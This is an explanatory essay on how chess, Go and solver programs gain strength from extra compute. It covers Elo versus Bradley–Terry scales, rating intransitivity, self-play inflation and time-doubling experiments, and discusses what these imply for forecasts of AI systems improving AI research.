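# Logarithmic Returns to Capability in Game Playing and Search

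## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Computer programs have outperformed the best human experts for years in chess, Go and several kinds of automated problem solving. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2009 a program on a phone could play at championship level. Programmers kept improving their programs after that, so the record of their progress runs from far below the best human to far above. Researchers use this record to study returns to capability, meaning how much more a system achieves once it becomes better than the best human, and what each further gain requires.

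What it takes to make a program stronger is a separate question from what the extra strength achieves. Making a program stronger mostly takes compute, meaning the amount of calculation it does, measured in operations, positions examined or time on fixed hardware. The extra strength can achieve very little, since one program may be clearly stronger than another and still draw with it in nearly every game. The usual finding is that each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant or shrinking amount of rated strength, and that extra strength stops changing results as play approaches perfection.

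### Why games and solvers

People have reasoned from chess to other intellectual work since computer chess began. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He hoped that a chess program would help researchers attack more significant problems, including circuit design, translation and logical deduction.

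A game also ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody has to judge the quality of the result. Programs can play many games quickly. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, put the number of notable human-computer games played under standard tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds. Programs therefore get their ratings almost entirely from playing each other. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the top program on one engine list was rated about 3230 in 2017. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the difference in strength.

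Solvers are a second source of evidence. A solver is a program that finds a solution to a formally stated problem or proves that none exists. Many solvers work on SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a logical formula. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula, and a researcher can run the same solver on the same thousand formulas with twice the time. Unlike a game player's score, a solver's score does not depend on an opponent. Research is rarely this easy to check or repeat, which is why people turn to games and solvers for evidence.

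### How a program searches

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole method. The possible games form a tree, with the empty board as the root and each legal move as a branch. There are at most 362,880 ways to fill the nine squares, so a computer can follow every line to its end and mark it as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, giving each position the best result that the player to move can force. This is the position's **game value**, the result when both sides play perfectly. The game value of the empty board is a draw.

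**Perfect play** is play that never changes the game value to the player's disadvantage. Suppose X opens in the centre. If O answers in a corner, the position remains a draw. If O answers in the middle of the top row, O will lose unless X makes a mistake. X takes the top left corner, and O must block the diagonal at the bottom right. X then takes the middle of the left column and threatens to complete two lines at once.

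Chess has the same structure. Shannon noted that every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. He imagined two players of unlimited intellect who survey the pieces, and at once either they agree to a draw or one of them resigns. Nearly everyone who studies the game believes that the starting position is a draw, though no one has proved it. The obstacle to a proof is the size of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120 lines. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

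A chess program looks ahead a limited distance and then estimates the value of the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a number to a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the same total for the other side. Such a formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead, so programs follow captures through to a quiet position before applying it.

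To choose a move, the program assumes its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Programmers call this minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White plays the first move.

Alpha-beta search arrives at the same choice with less work. After finding that the first move is worth +1, the program examines replies to the second. If the first of these gives −7, it can drop the second move, because that move is worth at most −7 to White whatever Black's other replies give. If the program happens to examine moves in a good order, it evaluates five positions instead of nine. According to Regan, each extra ply (a move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by between 30 and 40, and alpha-beta search can at best reduce this factor to about its square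 root, or 6. Modern engines get the factor below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at some risk of overlooking a good one.

One source of the logarithm is that each extra ply of search multiplies the work, so depth grows with the logarithm of compute. If each ply multiplies the work by 6, doubling compute adds about 0.4 of a ply; if it multiplies the work by 2, doubling compute adds one ply. Whether playing strength keeps pace with depth has to be measured.

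DeepMind's AlphaZero searches the tree differently. A neural network replaces the handwritten evaluation function. For each position, it outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result. The program runs a series of simulations from the current position. In each one it steps down the tree, favouring moves with a high probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the averages along the path. After the simulations, it plays the move it has visited most. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the network as controlling both the breadth and the depth of the tree, because the probabilities narrow the choice of moves and the values let the program judge a line without playing it to the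 end.

The difference between averaging and minimax matters because evaluations contain errors. Minimax picks out extreme values, so one large error deep in the tree can reach the root and decide the move. Errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, and Silver and colleagues offer this as the reason their method succeeded with a neural network. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, examined 70 million using alpha-beta search.

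With AlphaZero, we also need to distinguish two kinds of compute, because doubling one is a different experiment from doubling the other. Its makers used training compute once, in advance, on the millions of practice games from which the network learned. The program uses search compute to look ahead when choosing a move.

### Elo ratings and logarithmic returns

The standard measure of strength in chess is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is rated d points above the opponent, then

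expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a lead of 100 rating points has a predicted score of 0.64, or 64% of the points. The official table of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure for leads of 99 to 106 points. FIDE calls the scale "an arbitrary one". Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would not change them.

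AlphaZero's match with Stockfish fits the example. In 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which gave it 64 points and a rating lead of 100. A player who won 64 games and lost 36 would have the same lead. The rating difference does not show how many games were drawn, which matters a great deal when most games are draws.

**Logarithmic returns** mean that multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. The table below assumes, for illustration, that a program gains 50 Elo points each time its search compute doubles. The score is the program's predicted score, under the Elo formula, against a copy of itself with the original amount of compute.

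| Compute | Doublings | Rating gain | Predicted score | Compute added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 57% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 64% | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 | 70% | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 200 | 76% | 8 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 500 | 95% | 512 |

The first 50 points take one unit of compute, and the tenth 50 take 512. If computers double in speed at regular intervals, the rating still rises linearly over time. Returns are worse than logarithmic when each doubling adds fewer points than the last, say 50, then 40, then 30.

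The label also depends on the units of the output. A gain of 50 Elo points anywhere on the scale multiplies the predicted ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.33. We could therefore equally well describe the program in the table as getting a third stronger with every doubling, which is compound growth. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone applying the result to research has to say which one corresponds to useful output.

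### The ceiling

The table could be extended forever, but a real game has a **ceiling**, the highest score or rating that any player could reach, because nobody can do better than perfect play. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, draw every game. A decent but fallible player might draw 80% of games against any opponent and lose the rest. That player scores 40%, so the best possible opponent scores 60%, a lead of about 70 Elo points that even a thousand times more compute would not increase.

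Regan applies the argument to chess by supposing that a strong engine could draw some share of its games against any strategy, perhaps by varying its moves at random so that no opponent could prepare a win in advance. If the share were 20%, the engine would score at least 10%, and no opponent could earn a rating more than about 380 points above it from their games. Nobody knows the true share, so the argument shows that there is a ceiling but not where it is. Regan suspects that the ceiling is close in chess and higher in Go, where games last much longer and a tiny margin separates a win from a loss.

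A curve that flattens at the top therefore has two possible explanations. The program may be gaining less from each doubling, or it may be improving as fast as before in a game with little left to win. These explanations have different implications for a field like research, where no one has shown that a similar ceiling is near.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI systems that improve AI depend on the same quantities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there, and says humans still have an advantage in choosing problems and judging results. It includes a possible future in which returns diminish and progress levels off, though the company thinks this unlikely. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reports the opposite fear among people building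 AI, that progress will soon accelerate violently. In an October 2024 essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are and which other factors become the limit when intelligence is very high. At the time, he expected decreasing returns to dampen the effect of AI building better AI. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Progress speeds up if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to get, and slows if the next one gets harder faster than the researchers, human or artificial, get better.

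Forming a view on this from game records takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to choose a scale for strength, since the same games can show steady growth on one scale and a slowdown on another. The next is to measure how much chess engines, learned players, solvers and theorem provers each gain from a doubling of compute or from better software. Near perfect play, the measured gains need correction for draws, and the corrected figures need to be checked against positions whose game value a computer has proved and against games with handicaps. It makes sense to convert the result into a returns parameter r only after these checks. This parameter is the number of doublings of software efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research input eventually yields. The last step is to judge whether a game resembles research closely enough for the converted number to be useful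 evidence. People who cite chess against an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, disagree with their critics at this step.

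## Choosing a scale for strength

Measuring compute in operations or seconds is fairly uncontroversial, but playing strength has several possible scales, and the choice among them partly determines whether returns look logarithmic.

### From Elo ratings to Bradley–Terry strength

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each player a positive number γ, the player's **Bradley–Terry strength**. When players i and j meet,

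expected score of i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, γ, and a single draw decides the game. A player of strength 3 should therefore take 75% of the points against a player of strength 1.

Elo ratings contain the same information. If we take the Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)), and multiply top and bottom by 10^(r_i/400), we get

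expected score of i = 10^(r_i/400) / (10^(r_i/400) + 10^(r_j/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength γ = 10^(r/400), so a player's Elo rating is r = 400 log10 γ. Adding 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten, and adding about 120 doubles it.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, spell out what follows for compute. Suppose a program gains c Elo points each time its compute C grows tenfold, so that r = c log10 C plus a constant. Then

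γ ∝ C^α, with α = c/400.

If a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power law in compute. Neumann and Gros suggest that researchers sometimes overlooked power laws in game-playing programs because they plotted Elo ratings, where a power law appears as logarithmic growth.

The program in the earlier table gained 50 points per doubling of compute, or 166 per tenfold increase, which makes α about 0.42. Doubling its strength takes about 5.3 times the compute, so for this program returns to compute diminish on both scales. If compute grows exponentially over time, however, a plot against time shows the rating rising in a straight line and strength growing exponentially. Most arguments about chess progress are about graphs of this kind.

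### Is Elo the natural measure?

In 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten published a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Felten called Elo the "natural measure" of chess skill and used the graph to question whether self-improving machines would bring about an intelligence explosion.

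Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, calling the exponential of the Elo rating "ExpElo", which is effectively Bradley–Terry strength. Felten conceded that the two measures make identical predictions, and that anyone can turn a linear trend into an exponential one by exponentiating the measure. Felten defended Elo on the grounds that chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and that the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

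I doubt the classes help much in choosing a scale, since a federation that published strengths could draw the same boundaries and describe each class as about 3.2 times as strong as the one below.

A better argument for Elo is that differences in rating add up. A player who gains 50 points by studying endgames and another 50 by studying openings has gained 100, whereas the same two gains in strength, expressed as ratios, have to be multiplied. Adding is convenient for tracking many small improvements, but it does not establish how valuable they are.

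A reader named Sami Liedes rejected both scales. Liedes argued that we have only a ranking of players, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary and the rate at which those numbers grow is evidence of nothing. This goes too far, because match results give us more than a ranking. We can use ratings to predict whether A will take 51% or 99% of the points against B, which we can't do if we know only that A is better. But Liedes is right about growth rates. Elo and strength predict the same scores, so no result could be evidence that one rather than the other is the true quantity of skill.

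Felten accepted the objection as "arguably correct for chess" but thought that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. The choice of scale matters there too. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% adds 9 percentage points of accuracy, and cutting it again to 0.1% adds only 0.9, but each cut removes 90% of the errors.

### What 400 points buy

Suppose a human champion has a rating of 2850 and that engines have ratings on the same scale.

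| Rating | Strength relative to the champion | Expected score against the champion | Points dropped per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2850 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 3250 | 10 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 3650 | 100 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 4050 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

In a hundred games against the champion, an engine's first 400 rating points above the champion's level add about 41 points to its expected score. The second 400 add about 8, and the third less than 1. But an engine rated 3650 should still score 91% against one rated 3250, the same as the 3250 engine should score against the champion. The second 400 rating points therefore help little in beating the champion but a lot in beating the weaker engine.

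### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues test this dependence on the measure mathematically. They imagine two AI developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but only one keeps increasing its spending. They ask whether the richer developer's lead lasts.

Let P(C) be performance as a function of compute, smooth and never decreasing. After t years the poorer developer has a^t C₀ of compute and the richer has b^t C₀, with b > a > 1. The measure is **meek** if

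P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such a, b and starting amount C₀. Otherwise it is **mighty**. The lead on a mighty measure need not keep growing, and may settle at a constant.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure bounded above is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same upper limit and the difference between them vanishes. An unbounded measure P(C) of compute C is meek exactly when P(C) / log log C tends to zero, provided that its slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The threshold is log log C because the logarithms of the two developers' compute grow roughly as t log b and t log a, so the difference between them widens forever. Taking logarithms again turns their ratio into a difference, which settles at log(log b / log a).

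We can apply this test to the engines from the table. Suppose two developers start level with the champion and each gain 50 Elo points per doubling of compute. One doubles its compute every year, and the other quadruples it.

| Years | Ratings | Elo gap | Scores against the champion | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3050 and 3250 | 200 | 76.0% and 90.9% | 14.9 points |
| 8 | 3250 and 3650 | 400 | 90.9% and 99.0% | 8.1 points |
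| 16 | 3650 and 4450 | 800 | 99.0% and 99.99% | 1.0 point |

The Elo gap grows by 50 points a year, while the gap in score peaks at about 15 points and then closes. Fogelson and colleagues also use the example of chess, where better engines keep beating weaker ones but a cheap smartphone is already strong enough to defeat a world champion. The poorer developer has therefore caught up in win rate against humans.

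The theorem describes the distant future, so a lead that eventually vanishes can first grow for years. The table also ignores the ceiling, which Felten expected chess programs to approach within a few years. With a ceiling, Elo and strength are bounded as well, so both are meek by the same theorem. Whether Elo is meek also depends on the kind of compute. Fogelson and colleagues class it as meek with respect to search compute in the board game Hex, where it levels off.

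### When one number cannot describe a player

Both scales give each player a single number, which can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, so Elo would predict an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo fits exactly if and only if the rating gaps implied by head-to-head scores from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A add up to zero for every three players. They tested Elo on Go results, including a cycle that Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) had reported in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. The cycle involved the program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network to judge positions and the other a policy network to propose moves.

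| Pairing | Actual score of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this with three players. To illustrate with numbers, suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A is the best player, since A beats everyone. But if each pair plays 100 games, A collects 110 points and B collects 140, so Elo ranks B first.

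Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A plays only B, and B also plays C, Elo adds the gaps along the chain and places A about 546 points above C. If A plays C directly, the gap is 35. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the gaps fail to add up, some change in who plays whom will change the final ratings, however many games the players complete. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player's rating also rises when the pool is filled with copies of an opponent it beats. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), near-copies are enough to distort the ratings, which is a concern for any pool containing many versions of one engine.

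In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for cycles in more than a billion online games between humans. Cycles were most common in the middle of the rating range, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. Bertrand and colleagues studied 4.7 million games between strong players on the website Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, they recovered a fully transitive ranking, which they could not do as cleanly for the video game StarCraft II.

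That is less reassuring about engines built on different principles than about strong humans. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, considers the Elo model wrong when different kinds of Go program play each other, and suggests that ratings on one Go server drifted because a whole class of older programs had left. In chess, a forum post titled *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines* reports that the measured rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, shifted by 185 ± 69 points when its opponents changed. This is one tester's result, but at 50 points per doubling of compute, a shift of that size equals several doublings.

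### Ratings from self-play

Developers often test a new version of a program against an old one. This takes few resources, but beating the old version doesn't guarantee beating other opponents. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play training assumes it does, and that this assumption fails when strength is not transitive.

Engine authors have long discussed how self-testing affects ratings. Sedlak, in *self test*, typically found that the gain on CCRL, an independent engine rating list, was about half the gain measured in self-testing. zamar, in *On engine testing again!*, regards the exaggeration as useful, presumably because a larger difference is easier to detect, and adds that comparing two versions through outside opponents increases the error by a factor of √2. Self-testing can also understate a gain. CRoberson, in *Issue with self play testing*,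 taught an engine to defend against a new kind of attack on the king and measured a gain of 28 points. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large, because the old version never launched such attacks and so didn't test the new defence.

Rating errors can be much larger when a project chains together hundreds of versions. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018) warns readers not to get excited when the self-play rating rises or distressed when it falls. Over one stretch of 300 networks, the self-play rating dropped sharply while estimates based on outside engines rose or stayed flat. A user complained in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* that a network with a self-play rating of 2934 was performing at only 2200 to 2300 against ordinary engines. The Go program Leela Zero had a self-play rating of 15,000, according to *How strong is leela zero actually?*, compared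 with about 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero, whose makers had tied its scale to other programs. Part of each discrepancy may come only from the scales' different starting points.

For measuring returns, the main problem is that self-play inflates rating differences, and the resulting error is larger on the strength scale. Suppose each doubling adds 100 points in self-play but only 50 against outside opponents. After ten doublings, the rating gains are 1,000 and 500 points, which differ by a factor of two, but they correspond to 316-fold and 18-fold gains in strength.

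### Pools that never meet humans

The worked example put a champion and some engines on one scale, but as Sanjaya and colleagues note, an Elo rating is valid only within its own pool of players. If two pools differed only in their zero point, a modest number of games between them would align them. But they may also differ in how far apart they place players of different ability. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *this is the same stockfish we have here?* suspects that engine lists exaggerate the differences because a strong engine rarely has a bad day, but few games exist that could test this. An engine's rating of 3250 on such a list therefore doesn't justify predicting that it would score 91% against a champion rated 2850.

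In small games, ratings can measure how far a player is from perfect play, with no need for human opponents. Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play at zero on its scale for Hex, which is possible because a program can play perfectly on the paper's boards.

### Choosing by what is valued

A sensible rule is to decide which outcome matters, then use a scale on which equal steps are worth equal amounts to the person who wants that outcome. For someone who wants to beat a particular opponent, that scale is the expected score against that opponent. Developers competing with other engines should look at Elo gaps within a mixed pool. If failures cost money, the number of failures matters, and going from 9 to 1 per hundred is worth far more than going from 1 to 0.1. When the best performer takes the whole prize, only rank matters, and Fogelson and colleagues exclude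 such cases from their framework.

For research, the outcome might be the number of problems solved per year or the time taken to reach a particular result. Neither Elo nor Bradley–Terry strength measures these outcomes, so an analyst needs separate evidence of how they change as a system gets stronger. Without that evidence, the analyst should report the result on both scales, along with the raw scores and the list of opponents.

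## Measuring what chess engines gain from computing time and better software

Researchers measure returns in chess in two ways. They can play an engine against a copy of itself that has more time, so that only search compute differs. They can also compare the best programs of different years, but then both the computers and the software have improved. People quote both results as Elo points "per doubling", but only the matches between copies isolate the effect of doubling compute.

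### Setting up a time-doubling experiment

One copy of the engine gets time T for its moves and the other gets 2T. If the copy with more time takes a share s of the points, the Elo formula gives its gain as

gain = 400 log10(s / (1 − s)).

The experimenter then repeats the match at 2T against 4T, 4T against 8T and so on, because the gain at one speed does not reliably predict the gain at another.

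Everything except thinking time has to match between the two sides. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists the engine settings, the opening book, the endgame databases and the size of the hash table, which stores positions the engine has already examined. The table has to be big enough for the side with more time, because a longer search stores more positions. According to *Useful data*, a wiki page of test results from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 15.1 was about 48 points weaker with a 1-megabyte table than with a 64-megabyte one when each side had a minute plus a small increment per move. When the engines had four times as long, it was 95 points weaker with 1 megabyte than with 256. A table that is too small would therefore make extra time look less useful than it is.

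Moving first gives White an advantage. *Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) reports that when Heinz played the commercial engine Fritz against an identical copy, White scored 52.3% over 3,000 games, a lead of about 16 Elo points. That is as large as some of the gains people try to measure, so experimenters play each opening twice with the colours swapped. They also need many different openings, because two copies of an engine tend to repeat themselves from the same starting position, and similar games provide less information than varied ones.

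### How many games are enough

A game yields 1, ½ or 0 points. If s is the expected score and D the draw rate, the share of games that end in a draw, Haworth shows that the variance of a single game's score is s(1 − s) − D/4. In a close match s is about ½, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 × √(1 − D). Averaging over N games divides this by √N. Near an even score, each percentage point is worth about 6.95 Elo points, so

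standard error in Elo ≈ 695 × 0.5 × √(1 − D) / √N.

For lopsided matches, 695 becomes 174 / (s(1 − s)) and the full variance formula replaces the simplified one.

The formula is useful for judging a much-discussed result. In July 2021, Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, played Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds for 40 moves against itself with 45 seconds. After 100 games the slower copy was ahead by 14 Elo points, far below the 70 points per doubling that chess programmers usually quote. Hippke gives no draw rate. In similar matches with Stockfish 9, about 60% of games were draws, and with that assumption

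695 × 0.5 × √0.4 / √100 ≈ 22 points.

The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −29 to +57. A lead of 14 points means a score of 52 out of 100, for example 22 wins, 60 draws and 18 losses. If two of those wins had been losses, the match would have been tied. Even if 90% of the games were draws, the interval would still include zero. The result is therefore consistent with no gain, and also with a gain of 50 points. Hippke's published command includes no opening book, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated interval.

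At the same draw rate, about 950 games would shrink the margin of error to 14 points. Showing that returns diminish takes many more games, because it means comparing two gains that each have a margin of error. Distinguishing a gain of 14 points from a gain of 20 would take about 10,000 games in each match. Stockfish's FAQ similarly recommends tens of thousands of games to measure differences between top engines accurately.

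### Early experiments with search depth

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who wrote the software for the chess machine Belle, pioneered this kind of experiment but varied search depth instead of time. According to Heinz's survey of the field, versions of Belle that looked three to eight plies ahead gained an average of 246 points per extra ply in results published in 1982. In a larger experiment the following year, with depths of four to nine plies, the average gain was 217 points per ply. People at the time assumed that each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5, which would make 250 points per ply equal to about 100 points per doubling of speed.

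The gains in Thompson's later ratings seemed to shrink at greater depths, but each match had only 20 games. A 16–4 result implies a lead of 241 points with a standard error of 80 to 100. Over the next 15 years, other programmers got similar averages of 195 to 232 points per ply, but Heinz calculated that none of the experiments was large enough to measure differences in strength reliably.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, observed that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent took roughly 80% of the points. They argued that returns did diminish, but that the gain looked constant because programs made so many errors at depths up to nine plies that a deeper-searching program always had plenty to exploit. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, likewise called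 the apparent linear gain misleading and attributed it to properties of chess and of the programs.

Heinz was not convinced by their evidence and looked for the decline directly, eventually playing 3,000 games per match with Fritz 6. The version searching 6 plies gained 159 rating points over the version searching 5, while 12 plies gained only 84 over 11. As the searches deepened, the deeper side's wins fell from 56% of games to 35% and draws rose from 31% to 53%, but its losses stayed between 10% and 13%. Haworth recalculated the statistical errors with draws properly included and found, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the deeper side's score declined across the matches at 6, 8, 10 and 12 plies. He left open how much this result depended on using Fritz.

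Depth is an awkward measure of compute, however, because the amount of compute needed to search one ply deeper has changed greatly. *Useful data* records a search from the starting position in which Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30. At those depths, one doubling of compute added about three plies, whereas for Belle it added less than half a ply. Later experimenters therefore doubled the search time or the number of positions examined.

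### From hundreds of points to tens

Hippke's 100-game match used the most compute in a series. Stockfish 8 started with 17.5 million positions per move, enough for a CCRL rating of 3302, and Hippke repeatedly halved the compute until the engine had about 4,000 positions per move and a rating of 1903. Hippke also plotted results from an earlier experiment with the engine Houdini 3.

| Positions per move for the stronger copy | Stockfish 8: gain from the last doubling | Houdini 3: gain from the last doubling |
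|---|---|---|
| 8 thousand | 335 | 280 |
| 16 thousand | 201 | 237 |
| 33 thousand | 277 | 208 |
| 66 thousand | 86 | 179 |
| 130 thousand | 175 | 156 |
| 260 thousand | 53 | 136 |
| 530 thousand | 67 | 134 |
| 1.1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 2.1 million | 35 | 93 |
| 4.2 million | 28 | 79 |
| 8.7 million | 20 | – |
| 17.5 million | 14 | – |

Both engines gain around 300 Elo points per doubling of computing time when they can examine only a few thousand positions, and far fewer when they can examine millions. A single engine's Elo rating therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of its computing time.

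The individual figures are less reliable. The Stockfish column goes from 53 to 175 to 86 to 277 as compute falls. Chance alone can't explain these swings, because Hippke played 1,000 games per match in the lower half of the ladder, where the standard error should be about 10 points. Near the bottom, each move took about a millisecond, so delays in the clock or in the program running the match could have affected the results. The Houdini experiment fixed the number of positions searched instead of the time, and its curve is smooth.

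At the highest compute levels, the true gain from any single doubling might be zero, but the last four doublings together added 97 points. If each match had 100 games, the standard error of that total is about 44 points, so the sixteenfold increase in compute probably did improve play.

*Experiments*, a collection of computer-chess tests, gives a similar series for Stockfish 9, including draw rates. The 95% margins below come from the formula above.

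| Time for 40 moves | Games | Draws | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 against 30 seconds | 1,000 | 55% | 109 | ±14 |
| 30 seconds against 1 minute | 1,000 | 59% | 94 | ±14 |
| 1 against 2 minutes | 500 | 61% | 83 | ±19 |
| 2 against 4 minutes | 500 | 63% | 66 | ±19 |
| 5 against 10 minutes | 200 | 65% | 46 | ±28 |
| 10 against 20 minutes | 100 | 61% | 52 | ±43 |
| 20 against 40 minutes | 100 | 67% | 45 | ±39 |

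The fall from 109 to 66 is too large to be chance, but there are too few games to tell whether the gain kept falling after that. The 83 points gained by going from one minute to two differ from Hippke's 14 points at nearly the same speed by more than sampling error can explain. Hippke assumed a fast machine examining 7.8 million positions per second. If the other test used a slower computer, that would account for part of the gap, because its engine would have examined fewer positions in the same time, and extra time gains more when the search is smaller. Times from different experiments are comparable only if we know how many positions the engine examined in them.

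Guid and Bratko had three engines analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns also varied with the value of the position and the quality of the engine's evaluation function.

The Stockfish project has data from far more games. In an older match reported on its wiki page, a copy with eight minutes plus an increment beat a copy with one minute by 561 wins to 5, with 434 draws. That is a lead of 218 Elo points over three doublings of time, or 73 per doubling. When the shorter time was ten seconds, the results imply about 131 points per doubling.

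The newest results there show how much the choice of openings matters. In matches of about 72,000 games each, Stockfish 17 with one minute played Stockfish 14 with various amounts of time. When the openings were roughly balanced, raising version 14's time from four minutes to eight improved its result by only 12 points. From openings that give one side an early advantage, the same doubling improved it by 42 points. With balanced openings, 92% of the game pairs ended even, mostly because so many games were draws. Changing the opening book can therefore more than triple the measured gain per doubling.

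Some programmers expect the gain to vanish. In a 2016 forum discussion, *Doubling of time control*, the user Laskos extrapolated results for Komodo and estimated that doubling would add nothing once the engine reached a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writes that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling their speed. Blass offers no measurements, but the 12-point result makes the claim plausible for balanced openings at long time controls. The claim is wrong for fast games, where Stockfish 17.1 gained 29 ± 4 points from a 20% time advantage in the project's tests.

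### Old engines on new computers

Engines have also improved because programmers found better ways to search and evaluate. To separate this from faster hardware, we can run an old and a new engine on both an old and a new computer. Suppose that the four combinations get these ratings, which are invented for illustration:

| | 1997 computer | 2021 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 engine | 2500 | 2900 |
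| 2021 engine | 2900 | 3500 |

Replacing either the computer or the engine adds 400 points, and then replacing the other adds 600. The second replacement adds more because 200 points appear only when the new engine runs on the new computer. These 200 points could come from programmers adapting their engines to the machines they had.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for an experiment on the question in its title. He wanted to know how much software would improve if research effort grew enormously, and past progress would be a misleading guide if most of it came from adapting programs to bigger machines. He proposed comparing engines by the compute they need to reach a given level of play. One match would show how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine on old hardware,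 and another would show how much the old engine needs to beat the new one on new hardware.

In Christiano's example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. Software would then be 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level. The factor of 100 between these two gains would be adaptation.

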